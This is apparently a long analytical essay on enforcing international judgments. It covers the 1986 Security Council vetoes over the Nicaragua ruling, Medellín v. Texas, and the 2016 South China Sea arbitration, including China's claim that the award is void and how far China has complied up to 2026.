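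None of the three abstaining states called the judgment void. Sir John Thomson, the British ambassador, said in July that, as the only permanent member to accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction, Britain would not have objected to a resolution that merely took note of the ruling. In October he called compliance a clear Charter obligation and did not challenge the draft on legal grounds, but he abstained because Nicaragua had "largely brought its troubles upon itself". France objected to the references to the judgment, on both the substance and the court's role. Thailand's representative had no instructions in July because his country had just held an election and had not yet formed a new government. He recalled that Thailand had once lost a case at the court, disagreed with the ruling and complied anyway.

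Denmark, an American ally, voted for both drafts, though it thought in July, less than five weeks after the judgment, that an urgent call for compliance might be premature. Walters complained that eleven of the other fourteen members did not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. China was one of the eleven, but its representative said that the countries concerned should respect the ruling. Thirty years later, China rejected an award against itself.

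### Did the United States have to abstain?

A resolution passes with nine votes if no permanent member votes against it. Both drafts had eleven, so they would have passed if the United States had abstained. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires any Council member, permanent or elected, to abstain when it is party to a dispute and the vote is on a decision under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, or Article 52(3), which covers settlement through regional bodies. The rule is meant to stop a member from being "party, judge and jury at the same time", a phrase from a Council debate quoted in Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014).

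The first argument against applying this duty to Article 94(2) is textual. Article 27(3) names the two kinds of decision it covers, and decisions under Article 94, which is in Chapter XIV, are not among them. In an article on enforcing the court's decisions, Sachs concludes that the veto is unrestricted under Article 94(2). The history of the Charter also supports this reading. The great powers agreed to give up their votes on peaceful settlement when they were parties to the dispute, but they kept the veto over coercion, even against themselves. A binding measure to enforce a judgment seems much closer to coercion than to peaceful settlement.

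Supporters of abstention can answer that whether a state must abstain should depend more on the content of the resolution than on the article cited in the complaint. Chapter VI lists judicial settlement among the peaceful means states should use to settle disputes, and a resolution that only calls on a state to comply with a judgment is the kind of non-binding appeal the Council regularly makes under that chapter. It also seems odd that a state must abstain while its dispute is open but may vote once judges have ruled against it.

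The argument that the United States had to abstain works better for the July draft than for the October one. In July Nicaragua had complained about its dispute with the United States in general terms, and Walters later described the appeal to Article 94 as a "new procedural vehicle". By invoking the article in October, Nicaragua made its legal claim to enforcement clearer but weakened the case for abstention. A state that wins a future judgment would face the same choice, because the duty to abstain is easiest to defend when the state seeks the least from the Council. Even if it won the argument over abstention, it would get only a recommendation, and it would still need the permanent member's consent for anything binding.

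A permanent member can also argue that the duty to abstain under Article 27(3) does not apply because the matter is a "situation", which has no parties, rather than a "dispute". Walters and Thomson both insisted in 1986 that Central America's troubles were a regional problem and could not be reduced to a dispute between two countries. Neither mentioned Article 27(3), but their description of the conflict would have helped an American lawyer make this argument. The argument is less convincing after a judgment, since the court had already identified a legal dispute between the two countries.

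The main reason the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain has not stopped a veto is that nobody outside the Council applies it. Although the October president's country, the United Arab Emirates, had sponsored the draft, he announced that it had failed because of the American vote. Ghana's representative, another sponsor, regretted the veto but called it legal. Astorga had said in July that the United States "merely exercised its right" to veto, but in October she called the second veto a violation of international law. A president could in principle rule that a party's vote does not count, and the ruling would stand unless the Council overturned it, but no one tried this in 1986. Each permanent member has an interest in leaving the rule unenforced because it may later want to veto a resolution in a dispute of its own.

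The last clear example of a member abstaining under the rule was in 1960, according to Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008). Argentina, then an elected member, did not vote on its own complaint that Israel had seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann on Argentine territory. Australia and Ukraine raised the duty to abstain in October 2014, seven months after Russia vetoed a draft on Crimea. Interest has grown again since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which Kato (2025) cites in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, but so far it has led mostly to articles about the rule and to fewer actual abstentions.

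### Taking the judgment to the General Assembly

Three days after the second veto, Nicaragua submitted a *Draft resolution* (1986) to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 3 November as *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), by 94 votes to three, with 47 abstentions. The United States, El Salvador and Israel voted against. The resolution contains the same urgent call for full and immediate compliance that the United States had just blocked in the Council. The Assembly repeated the call in each of the next three years.

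These resolutions showed that very few governments were willing to vote with the United States. They did not bind the United States, because the Assembly can only make recommendations. It can recommend sanctions, but each government decides whether to impose them. The 47 abstentions suggest that many governments did not want a confrontation with Washington, even over a non-binding resolution.

Under Resolution 76/262, adopted in April 2022, the Assembly's president must call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already dealing with the same situation in an emergency special session. The vetoing state may speak first, and the Assembly does not have to adopt anything. Nicaragua got a debate and a resolution in six days without this rule, partly because the Assembly was already in session that autumn. The new procedure would be more useful to a country without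 enough diplomatic support to get a meeting on its own. It makes a permanent member's veto more embarrassing but does not change the veto's legal effect.

### Countermeasures

A state that has won a case may also put pressure on the loser on its own. It can take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as breaking off talks or cutting aid. It can also take countermeasures, such as freezing the other government's assets or suspending a trade treaty. These acts would normally be illegal, but the law excuses them because they respond to another state's breach. Under the 2001 articles of the UN's International Law Commission, countermeasures must be proportionate, must aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and may not involve force.

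Article 94(2) does not give the Council exclusive authority over enforcement, as Al Qahtani (2003) concludes in a thesis. Sachs agrees that self-help remains possible but thinks the winning state must go to the Council first. Against a permanent member, that step is likely to be a formality, though it takes time.

Countermeasures depend on leverage, so a strong state can use them to enforce a judgment against a weak one much more easily than the reverse. The United States had imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua in 1985, so by the time of the judgment Nicaragua had very little left to suspend. A country that supplies something the losing state badly needs would have more leverage, but it would also have to expect retaliation.

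Garay and colleagues propose to solve this by letting every state take part in enforcement. They argue first that when the ICJ finds a breach of an obligation owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on genocide, other states may act on that finding. They then make a bolder argument that covers every judgment. The Charter forbids states to settle disputes by force, so states need a peaceful alternative, and the court is the main one. Ignoring any judgment therefore harms all states, they argue, and any state may use countermeasures to enforce it, even if it had nothing to do with the case.

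The first step has some support in the court's own practice, since the judges let Gambia sue Myanmar over genocide against people who were not Gambian. But a right to sue doesn't include a right to break a treaty in response, and the International Law Commission deliberately left open whether states that a breach has not injured may take countermeasures. The second step is harder to accept. Under Article 59 of the Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and it isn't obvious why they should owe the duty to obey it to all other states. The proposal could also give large powers a new excuse for sanctions they already wanted to impose. Garay and colleagues discuss textual conflict, disorder and unequal power as objections.

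They also suggest measures inside the UN, such as refusing to elect a defiant state's candidate to the court. Judges need an absolute majority in both the Assembly and the Council, and no veto applies to those votes, as Wiheba explains. Russia's candidate lost in November 2023, leaving the country without a judge at the ICJ for the first time. That hurts a government's prestige, but it did not change anything on the battlefield in Ukraine. Suspending or expelling a member would be far more serious, but both require a recommendation from the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto its own punishment.

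### National courts

Anyone holding an unenforced judgment might turn to national courts, because they have bailiffs and can give orders to officials. A winning state could try to seize the loser's property in a third country, but state immunity protects embassies, warships and most other government assets. Nicaragua also never had a fixed sum to collect.

The other possibility is to sue in the losing state's own courts. Americans living in Nicaragua tried this in *Committee of US Citizens Living in Nicaragua v. Reagan*, seeking to stop the contra funding. In October 1988 a federal appeals court in Washington held that Article 94 creates duties between governments and gives private people no right to enforce a judgment. It added that under American law a newer statute overrides an older treaty, so Congress could fund the contras even if this broke the Charter. The plaintiffs also argued that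 obedience to the ICJ is one of the few rules from which no state may ever depart, but the court found no agreement among states that it is.

A better test came in 2008, in a case where compliance would have been easy. Four years earlier, in a suit brought by Mexico, the ICJ found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans on death row because police had not told them that they could contact their consulate. The ICJ required American courts to review the convictions and sentences to see whether the violation had done any harm, but it did not order the men's release. In May 2004 Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of one of them, Osbaldo Torres, citing the ruling among his reasons. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the ICJ ruling. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, who had taken part in the murder of two teenage girls in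 Houston.

In *Medellín v. Texas* the US Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the ICJ's ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that American judges could not apply it as domestic law. He read Article 94(1), under which a state "undertakes to comply", as a promise of future action by its political branches. He also cited Article 94(2), which provides only one remedy for non-compliance, an appeal to the Security Council. The president and Senate had known in 1945 that the United States could veto any such appeal. Roberts reasoned that the United States would lose this option of not complying if judgments took effect automatically in American courts. He also held that the president could not turn the ruling into domestic law by himself.

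This argument gives the veto much more power than the Charter does, because under the Charter a state must still comply after a veto. The Supreme Court treated the veto as evidence that the United States had meant to keep the option of not complying, and relied on that evidence to hold that US courts could not enforce the judgment. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought that a promise to comply with a final judgment was definite enough for judges to apply without a new law.

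Congress could still have passed a statute requiring the reviews but did not. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, less than three weeks after the ICJ had ordered the United States to prevent it.

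## The South China Sea arbitration: denying that the tribunal had jurisdiction

In *Medellín*, the US Supreme Court accepted that a ruling of the International Court of Justice bound the United States but held that American courts need not apply it. China, by contrast, has never accepted that it is bound by the South China Sea arbitration award of 12 July 2016. Its government argues that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, so the award has no legal effect.

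China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia have competing claims to islands and reefs in the South China Sea. Chinese maps show a nine-dash line around most of the sea, but before the arbitration China had never said exactly what rights it claimed inside the line. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, a reef west of the Philippine island of Luzon. Chinese patrol ships intervened, and within a few months China controlled access to the shoal. On 22 January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), and four weeks later China returned the filing.

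### How the Philippines could sue China

China consented to arbitration when it ratified UNCLOS in 1996. The convention allows almost no reservations, so a state that joins it also accepts Part XV, the chapter on settling disputes. Under Part XV, the parties must first try to settle a dispute by peaceful means of their own choice. If that fails, either can take a dispute about the "interpretation or application" of the convention to a court or tribunal for a binding decision. States may choose in advance between the ICJ, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg and two kinds of arbitration. If they have not chosen, or have chosen differently, the dispute goes to an arbitral tribunal under Annex VII. This dispute went to one because neither China nor the Philippines had chosen.

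Article 298 lets a state exclude certain subjects from compulsory settlement by declaration, and on 25 August 2006 China excluded all of them. Its declaration covers disputes over sea boundaries and "historic bays or titles", military activities, some law enforcement, and matters before the Security Council. The law enforcement exception applies only to fisheries and marine research in the exclusive economic zone, the 200-mile zone where a coastal state has sole rights to the fish, oil and gas. Disputes over the rest of the convention remained subject to compulsory settlement.

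An Annex VII tribunal normally has five members. Each side names one, and the two sides choose the other three together. If one side stays away, the president of the Hamburg tribunal fills the empty seats. The Philippines named Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German judge. China stayed away, giving up its own choice of arbitrator and a veto over three more, so the president, Shunji Yanai of Japan, appointed the other four. Chinese officials later attacked Yanai's role because Japan has its own island dispute with China, but the convention disqualifies the president from appointing arbitrators only if he is a national of one of the parties.

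The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) is an intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1899, that provides administrative services to tribunals. It acted as the registry in this case, according to its case page, *The South China Sea Arbitration*. It passed on correspondence, organised hearings and published documents, but did not choose the arbitrators or decide anything. News reports often wrongly credit the PCA with the ruling, and some wrongly call it a UN court. China wrote to the PCA on 1 August 2013 to repeat that it did not accept the arbitration, and never appointed a representative.

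### Claims built to avoid sovereignty and boundaries

The Philippines asked the tribunal how much sea each feature in the Spratly Islands, a scattered group of small islands and reefs, entitled its owner to, whoever that was. It could not ask the tribunal to decide who owned the islands, because UNCLOS does not deal with the ownership of land, or to draw a sea boundary, because China had excluded boundary disputes.

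As in Vanuatu's dispute with France, the maritime zones a state can claim around a feature depend on whether it is a full island, with an economic zone, or a rock, with only a territorial sea. A low-tide elevation, which the sea covers at high tide, has no zone of its own.

If none of the Spratlys could generate an economic zone, China had no zone there that could overlap with the one the Philippines measures from its main islands, apart from small circles around the rocks. The tribunal would then have no boundary to draw, and could find that a place such as Mischief Reef lay in the Philippine zone and judge what China had done there. But a single island that generated an economic zone, if close enough to create an overlap, would have defeated much of the case, because only a boundary could have settled which state had rights in the overlap.

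For this reason the most important feature in the case was Itu Aba, which the Philippines had left out of its original claim. Itu Aba, held by Taiwan, is the largest natural island in the Spratlys and has fresh water and trees. In its position paper of 7 December, the Government of the People's Republic of China (2014) complained that the Philippines had omitted the island deliberately. The tribunal examined it anyway and asked for more evidence, and the Philippines sent a further written response in April 2016.

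The tribunal decided most of the jurisdictional questions in a unanimous award on 29 October 2015. It accepted jurisdiction over seven of the Philippines' fifteen claims, postponed its decision on another seven until it had heard the facts, and told the Philippines to clarify the last one.

### The exception for military activities

In 2015 the tribunal postponed deciding whether China's activities were military because it first needed to know what China had been doing at each reef. In 2016 it reached opposite conclusions about two nearby places.

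At Mischief Reef, China had built an artificial island large enough for a runway. Chinese officials had repeatedly described the construction as mainly civilian, and President Xi Jinping said in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands. The tribunal would not treat an activity as military when the state carrying it out had consistently said it was not, so the exception for military activities did not apply and the tribunal could rule on the construction.

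At Second Thomas Shoal, a small group of Philippine marines live on the *Sierra Madre*, a rusting ship that the Philippines ran aground there in 1999. Chinese government vessels had tried to stop supplies from reaching them. Because armed forces were facing each other, the arbitrators considered the situation plainly military and declined jurisdiction over it, although China was not there to argue that the exception for military activities applied.

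The tribunal gave great weight to how China described its own construction and did not decide for itself what the runways were for. The awkward result is that a government that openly calls an operation military has a better chance of avoiding an UNCLOS tribunal than one that denies a military purpose. Still, it would have been strange to let China tell its neighbours that the islands were civilian and then escape a ruling because they were military.

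### The findings of 12 July 2016

The tribunal's best-known finding concerns the nine-dash line, but it first had to decide whether China's declaration, which excludes disputes about "historic titles", covered this one. It read "title" to mean sovereignty over an area of sea. China was claiming only a right to the fish, oil and gas inside the line, while accepting that other countries' ships and aircraft could pass freely. China wrote in its position paper that it always respects freedom of navigation and overflight in the South China Sea. The exception therefore did not apply.

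China then lost on the substance. According to the abstract of *The South China Sea Arbitration (12 July 2016) PCA Case No. 2013-19*, most of the area was high seas before UNCLOS, so ships from any country could sail and fish there. Chinese fishermen had worked there for centuries, but so had others, and using a freedom open to everyone does not create a special right. The tribunal found no evidence that China had historically kept others away from the resources. Any such right would in any case have ended when China joined UNCLOS, which gives each coastal state the resources of its own zone.

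The tribunal found that no feature in the Spratlys could have an exclusive economic zone. It asked whether the features in their natural condition, without desalination plants or imported soil, could support a stable community or an economy that did not depend on outside supplies. Fishermen had stayed on Itu Aba for parts of the year, and Japanese companies had once mined guano there, but the tribunal thought neither was enough. U.S. Pacific Command's *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitral Award* (2026), a notice from American military lawyers, lists the tribunal's findings.

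| Features | Status | Zone of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Scarborough Shoal, Cuarteron, Fiery Cross, Johnson, McKennan and Gaven (North) reefs | Rocks | 12-mile territorial sea |
| Itu Aba, Thitu, West York and Spratly Island | Rocks in law, despite their size | 12-mile territorial sea |
| Mischief, Subi, Hughes and Gaven (South) reefs, Second Thomas Shoal | Low-tide elevations | None |

Because no Chinese zone overlapped the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the tribunal could rule on conduct there. It found that China had violated Philippine rights by obstructing oil exploration at Reed Bank, by failing to stop Chinese boats from fishing at Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal, and by building on Mischief Reef without permission.

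The tribunal treated Scarborough Shoal separately because it is a rock with a territorial sea, and the tribunal could not decide which state owned it. It held that Filipinos had fished there for generations and that traditional fishing rights survive in another state's territorial sea. China had therefore acted unlawfully when it kept them out after May 2012, even if it owned the shoal. Chinese fishermen would have the same protection if the shoal belonged to the Philippines. The tribunal also found that Chinese patrol ships had created a serious risk of collision near the shoal.

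The environmental findings show how the tribunal handled evidence in China's absence. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), the final award, reports that China had created about 12.8 million square metres of land on seven reefs since the end of 2013, mostly while the case was under way. The tribunal appointed its own coral experts to check the Philippine evidence. They relied partly on a study of satellite images, which found that the work had directly destroyed up to 60 per cent of the shallow habitat on those reefs. The experts expected the harm to be almost permanent where dredgers had buried the reef.

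China had made its case on the environment only in public statements, so the tribunal collected them, asked its experts to test them and invited China to comment. Chinese scientists had said that the construction avoided the spawning seasons of several fish, but the experts checked satellite and aerial pictures and found construction during those months. China's State Oceanic Administration had called the impact "partial, temporary, controllable, and recoverable". The experts thought that large areas would take decades or centuries to recover, if they recovered at all. The tribunal had "no doubt" that the damage was devastating and found several breaches of the duty to protect the marine environment. It also saw no convincing evidence that China had tried to coordinate the work with its neighbours.

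The tribunal declined to make a finding on the Philippines' accusation that China had tolerated fishing with cyanide and explosives, because it had little evidence from the previous decade. It suggested that China might have taken steps to prevent the practice.

### China's case that the awards are void

China set out its objections in its position paper of December 2014, before either award. IMOA's *The Jurisdictional Rubicon*, a critique of the position paper, notes that China released it two days after a US State Department study questioned the legality of the nine-dash line. China insisted that the paper did not amount to taking part in the case, but the tribunal treated it as a formal objection and held a separate hearing on jurisdiction in July 2015. The tribunal therefore considered China's arguments, but China had no lawyer at the hearing to develop them or answer questions.

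The position paper mainly argues that the dispute is really about sovereignty. It says that rights over the sea come from owning land, so a tribunal cannot find that China claims too much sea until someone has decided which islands are China's. China accused the Philippines of "putting the cart before the horse". The tribunal agreed that the two countries have a dispute over sovereignty but held that they could have other disputes as well. It found that it could rule on the Philippine claims without deciding ownership, even by implication, and that the real aim of those claims was not to strengthen the Philippines' position on ownership. For example, it could assume that China owned every island in the Spratlys and still find that none of them had an economic zone.

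This is convincing for rocks, but less so for low-tide elevations. China claims sovereignty over Mischief Reef, and that claim had no basis left once the tribunal held that the reef is not land a state can acquire and that it lies on the Philippine continental shelf. China had anticipated the problem in its position paper, which pointed out that UNCLOS does not state whether low-tide elevations can be territory, that the ICJ had said in 2001 that treaty law did not address the question, and that the ICJ gave no legal basis when it declared in 2012 that they cannot be appropriated. The tribunal could fairly reply that deciding whether something counts as land differs from deciding who owns it, but for Mischief Reef the distinction made little practical difference.

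China's fallback argument in the paper is that, even if the case is about UNCLOS, the status of islands and the extent of each side's rights are steps in drawing a boundary, and China had excluded boundary disputes. Stefan Talmon, a professor of international law at Bonn, also argued in 2014 that the tribunal should not hear the case. The arbitrators answered that a dispute over whether a zone exists is separate from a dispute over how to divide two overlapping zones, and that Article 298 excludes only the second. On China's reading, neighbours without an agreed boundary could keep almost any dispute over maritime rights out of court. Under the tribunal's reading, however, a careful lawyer can split a boundary dispute into parts and submit those that a tribunal may decide.

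The paper warned that if this succeeded, the declarations 35 states had made under Article 298 would lose their value, because a claimant could just assert that a dispute fell outside them. But the claimant also has to persuade the tribunal, and the Philippines failed to do so over Second Thomas Shoal.

In 2018 the Chinese Society of International Law developed the boundary argument in a critical study of both awards, more than 500 pages long. The society argues that the Spratlys form a single archipelago, which as a whole would generate an economic zone. That zone would overlap with the Philippine one, so the tribunal would lose jurisdiction over much of the case. UNCLOS lets only archipelagic states, such as Indonesia and the Philippines, draw lines around whole island groups. The society replies that customary law gives continental states a similar right, and cites countries that have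 drawn such lines around distant island groups, as Ecuador has around the Galápagos. The tribunal knew of this practice but did not think it had created a rule that overrode the convention.

The study also criticizes the strict test for islands, and this criticism has more support outside China. If Itu Aba is a rock, the economic zones that Japan claims around Okinotorishima, France around Clipperton and the United States around several Pacific islets look doubtful. None of these states has given up its zone. Such widespread practice is a serious argument that the tribunal read the article too narrowly, though states have an interest in claiming as much sea as they can. Vanuatu's new case against France may show whether another Annex VII tribunal will read the article the same way.

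China also argues that the Philippines had promised to negotiate. In a 1995 joint statement, the two governments spoke of "eventually negotiating a settlement", and in a 2002 declaration, China and Southeast Asian countries agreed to resolve their disputes through consultations and negotiations. Under UNCLOS, such an agreement can block arbitration if it rules out other procedures. The tribunal held that the 2002 declaration was a political document, as Chinese officials had called it, and that neither text clearly excluded arbitration. China could fairly cite the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* case of 2000, in which an earlier tribunal held that an exclusion need not be express. The South China Sea tribunal disagreed with that decision, which it was free to do because one arbitral tribunal does not bind another.

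The position paper undermines this argument. It says that negotiation was the only permitted way to settle the dispute, with no time limit, but also that the two countries had "never engaged in negotiations" on the subject of the case. If both statements are true, the Philippines might have had to wait indefinitely for talks that had not started after seventeen years.

### From a wrong award to a void one

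China's arguments, if correct, show only that the tribunal made mistakes. To conclude that the awards are void, China must also show that a state may decide for itself when a tribunal has exceeded its powers. The position paper is cautious on this point. It accepts Article 288(4) of UNCLOS, under which a tribunal settles disputes over its own jurisdiction, and says that China "respects that competence". But it adds that a tribunal may not use this power to override a state's right to choose how to settle its disputes. China's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2015), issued the day after the award on jurisdiction, was less cautious and called the award "null and void".

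If the limit on Article 288(4) lets the losing state make the final decision, the article has no purpose. Awards are also final and cannot be appealed unless both sides agreed to an appeal in advance. U.S. Pacific Command makes the same points against China, but the United States has never joined UNCLOS and is an ally of the Philippines.

International law recognises that an award can be void, for instance if arbitrators decide something the parties never submitted to them. The United States used this argument in 1911 to reject an award dividing the Chamizal, a disputed tract of land at El Paso, with Mexico. The two countries settled the matter by treaty in 1963. But a state that considers an award void can also let judges decide. Nicaragua denied for decades that a 1906 award on its border with Honduras was valid, until the two countries took the question to the ICJ. In 1960 the court held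 that the award was valid, and Nicaragua gave up the territory. In 1991 the court rejected a similar challenge by Guinea-Bissau to an award on its maritime boundary with Senegal. In both cases the judges considered only whether the award was void, which is much harder to prove than that it was wrong.

Neither the Philippines nor China could have forced the other to litigate the award's validity at the ICJ, though they could have agreed to do so. As long as no court hears the challenge, China's claim that the award is void remains the opinion of the losing party and does not release China from complying.

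### Calling a ruling void and breaking it openly

A state that calls a ruling void and goes on as before is as much in breach of the law as one that admits its duty and fails to perform it, but its denial makes it harder to comply later. The United States admitted that it had to review the cases of the Mexican prisoners, so the argument moved to how it would do so, and President Bush could tell state courts to comply without contradicting his own government. A Chinese leader who told the coast guard to respect the 2016 award would be conceding that the arbitrators had jurisdiction.

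Because China denies that the tribunal had jurisdiction, it rejects everything in the awards, including parts it might have welcomed, such as the protection Chinese fishermen would have at Scarborough Shoal if the Philippines owned it. If China wants to do something the awards require, it has to present this as goodwill or as part of a negotiated deal.

Insisting that the ruling is void also helps preserve the legal argument against it. In 1960 the ICJ ruled against Nicaragua partly because its government had treated a border award as valid for years before challenging it. A state that wants to argue that a ruling is void therefore has good reason to protest early and avoid any act that looks like acceptance. This may partly explain why China refused even to name an arbitrator and has repeated its rejection so often.

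The denial also lets China present itself as a defender of the law of the sea. The position paper claims that staying away would protect the "authority and solemnity" of the international legal regime for the oceans. A government that admits a breach cannot make that claim, but its admission does not weaken the court's authority over the next case. China's argument could weaken it, because any state that loses on jurisdiction could copy it.

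## What became of the South China Sea award after 2016

China rejects every part of the award, so its official statements are a poor guide to how far it has complied. Within three months of the ruling, Ku and Mirasola (2016), in *Tracking China's Compliance with the South China Sea Arbitral Award*, began following what China did, at a time when most analysts assumed it would comply with none of the award. By 2019 China was acting in line with two of the findings, though probably not because of the ruling, and it has since stopped doing so for at least one of them.

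### The findings one by one

The most useful count of China's compliance is *Failing or Incomplete*, a July 2019 report card by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), part of a Washington think tank. AMTI picked out eleven findings that China could act on and compared each with China's recent conduct. It judged that China was complying with two and violating eight, and that China's position on the last was too vague to assess. The right-hand column below adds later events, many from a chronology by U.S. Pacific Command. The chronology comes from a rival military, but it gives dates and cites news reports for many entries.

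| Finding | Complying in July 2019? | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| China has no historic rights beyond its UNCLOS zones | No | China claimed them again in July 2026 |
| Scarborough Shoal and the Spratlys have no economic zone | Unclear | China's wording is still ambiguous |
| Second Thomas Shoal lies in the Philippine zone | No | Chinese personnel boarded Philippine navy boats there in June 2024 |
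| China built on Mischief Reef unlawfully | No | The base remains |
| The oil and gas at Reed Bank belong to the Philippines | No | The Philippines ended talks on joint development in June 2022 |
| China may not ban Filipinos from fishing in their own zone | No | China announced its summer ban again in 2024 and 2025 |
| China must restrain its own fishermen in that zone | No | Chinese militia boats helped attack a Filipino fishing fleet at Sabina Shoal in December 2025 |
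| Filipinos may fish at Scarborough Shoal | Yes, outside the lagoon | Chinese vessels drove fishermen away in March 2026 |
| China must stop harmful harvesting of endangered species | No | A black market in giant clams persists |
| China's island-building unlawfully damaged reefs | Yes, since the work had ended | New dredging began in October 2025, outside the area of the case |
| Chinese ships must not create a risk of collision | No | Two Chinese ships collided while chasing a Philippine vessel in August 2025 |

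By the same method, China would now be counted as complying with at most one finding in eleven. The method gives every finding equal weight, although letting fishermen back to a reef is a far smaller concession for China than giving up a naval and air base. It also does not account for why China complied, and respect for the award is not the best explanation for either of the two findings China satisfied in 2019.

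At Scarborough Shoal, the Chinese coast guard began letting Filipinos fish around the outside of the reef in late 2016, apparently as a favour to the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte. According to AMTI, Duterte later claimed to have made a secret verbal deal with Xi Jinping to tolerate Chinese fishing in the Philippine zone in return for this access. If he did, China complied with the award on Filipino fishing at the shoal in exchange for permission to break it by fishing in the Philippine zone.

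The arrangement did not last under Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. China placed a floating barrier at the shoal in 2023, declared a nature reserve there in September 2025 and cited the reserve a month later to keep Filipinos out. In March 2026, Chinese coast guard, militia and navy vessels used sirens and speedboats to expel fishermen in what China called a "clearing operation". Collinson (2026), a commentary for an Australian research institute, notes that a floating platform appeared in the lagoon in May and was gone by the end of June. The legal finding stayed the same throughout, while relations between the two governments changed a great deal, so fishing access probably depended much more on diplomacy than on law.

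China stopped building islands in the Spratlys in late 2016 because it had run out of room. It has since started dredging at Antelope Reef in the Paracels, further north. According to CSIS's *Come Hague or High Seas*, the new island covers about 6 square kilometres and is on course to be China's largest in the South China Sea. The Paracels were not part of the Philippine case, so the award does not forbid this work. But in 2019 CSIS's Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative warned that new dredging "elsewhere" could change its verdict on China's compliance, and the environmental duties the tribunal applied in the Spratlys hold in the Paracels too.

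In 2015 Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, and the tribunal partly relied on that assurance. Between 2017 and 2022, however, China deployed missiles, jamming equipment and combat aircraft on Mischief Reef and two other reefs. If the Philippines sued over the Mischief Reef base today, China could invoke the exception for military activities much more convincingly than it could have in 2015.

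The worst violence of the decade was at Second Thomas Shoal. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards boarded Philippine navy boats bringing supplies to the marines there, and a Philippine sailor was badly hurt. The next month the two governments reached a provisional understanding on supply trips. The award does not cover most of the violence at the shoal because the tribunal had declined to rule on the standoff there, so the Philippines cannot cite the award as a judgment on the boarding.

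China's legal language has changed a little since the award, but China still claims the historic rights that the tribunal rejected. AMTI found in 2019 that Chinese officials were mentioning the nine-dash line less often, and the foreign ministry left it out of its July 2026 statement on the award. But an official map published in 2023 still shows the line, with a tenth dash east of Taiwan. ICAS's *South China Sea Arbitration at 10*, an essay from a Washington institute sympathetic to Beijing's position, describes the line as representing sovereignty over the islands and "historic rights in relevant waters".

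### How other governments came to support the award

Duterte took office twelve days before the award and said that December that he would set it aside. Foreign support had already faded by then. Before the ruling, 40 countries had said that it would be binding and called on both sides to respect it. A month afterwards, AMTI could find only seven that publicly called on both sides to do so. Another 33 had made positive statements without calling for compliance, nine had been vague or neutral, and six had rejected the award. AMTI later blamed Duterte for the loss of international pressure. Other governments had little reason to demand more for the Philippines than its own president did, but his conduct can hardly explain all of a drop that happened in his first six weeks in office.

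States took up the award again in an exchange of diplomatic notes at the United Nations. In December 2019 Malaysia asked a UN commission to review its claim to seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. Malaysia measured the claim as if no island in the Spratlys had an economic zone. China objected and claimed historic rights. The Philippines relied on the award in its reply to China in March 2020, and Indonesia did so in May, citing the finding that no feature in the Spratlys has an economic zone. Vietnam and Malaysia rejected China's claims on similar grounds without naming the award. Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand also sent notes.

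These notes have some legal value because judges may read a long silence as consent, as the ICJ did with Nicaragua's declaration. By objecting in writing, the coastal states made it harder for China to argue later that they had acquiesced.

In July 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo aligned the American position with the tribunal's and declared that China had no lawful claim to Mischief Reef or Second Thomas Shoal. The United States had previously called the award binding on China and the Philippines but had not adopted the findings as its own view of the law. Later administrations kept Pompeo's policy. In his statement *On The 9th Anniversary Of The Philippines-China South China Sea Arbitral Tribunal*, Secretary of State Rubio (2025) accused China of ignoring a binding decision. Duterte himself told the UN General Assembly in September 2020 that the award was part of international law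 and beyond compromise.

Marcos, who took office in June 2022, has used the award far more than his predecessor did. His government publishes footage of Chinese ships ramming Philippine boats and firing water cannon at them, and it has given American forces access to more bases. In November 2024 he signed a law defining the country's maritime zones. Two days later China announced its own baselines around Scarborough Shoal, and in July 2025 it sanctioned the former senator who was the law's main author. In June 2026 it also sanctioned the serving defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, and his family. These sanctions suggest that China thinks the award matters, though Teodoro had also angered Beijing by strengthening military ties with China's rivals.

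The Philippines has also had to follow the award in its own claims. In July 2026 it deposited a chart with the UN showing a 12-mile territorial sea around Scarborough Shoal and a contiguous zone, where a state has limited policing powers, out to 24 miles, according to MarineLink's *China Refuses Philippine "Baselines" Around Disputed Scarborough Shoal* (2026). It did not claim an economic zone from the shoal, which the tribunal had classed as a rock. China called the chart illegal because it claims the shoal as its own territory. The tribunal had no power to decide who owns the shoal.

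### The tenth anniversary

On 12 July 2026, the award's tenth anniversary, fourteen governments jointly called it final and binding and urged both parties to abide by it. They also agreed with the tribunal that China's claims to historic rights have no legal basis. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on the Tenth Anniversary of the Philippines-China South China Sea* (2026) lists the fourteen as the Philippines, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and seven EU members (Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Slovenia).

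In a separate statement the same day, the European Union (2026) called on the parties to respect the award and implement it fully, but did not repeat the tribunal's conclusions about China's claims. Counting all 27 EU members, 34 states, including the Philippines, called for compliance that day, compared with the seven AMTI counted in August 2016. France, whose economic zone around Clipperton looks doubtful under the award, joined the call only through the EU.

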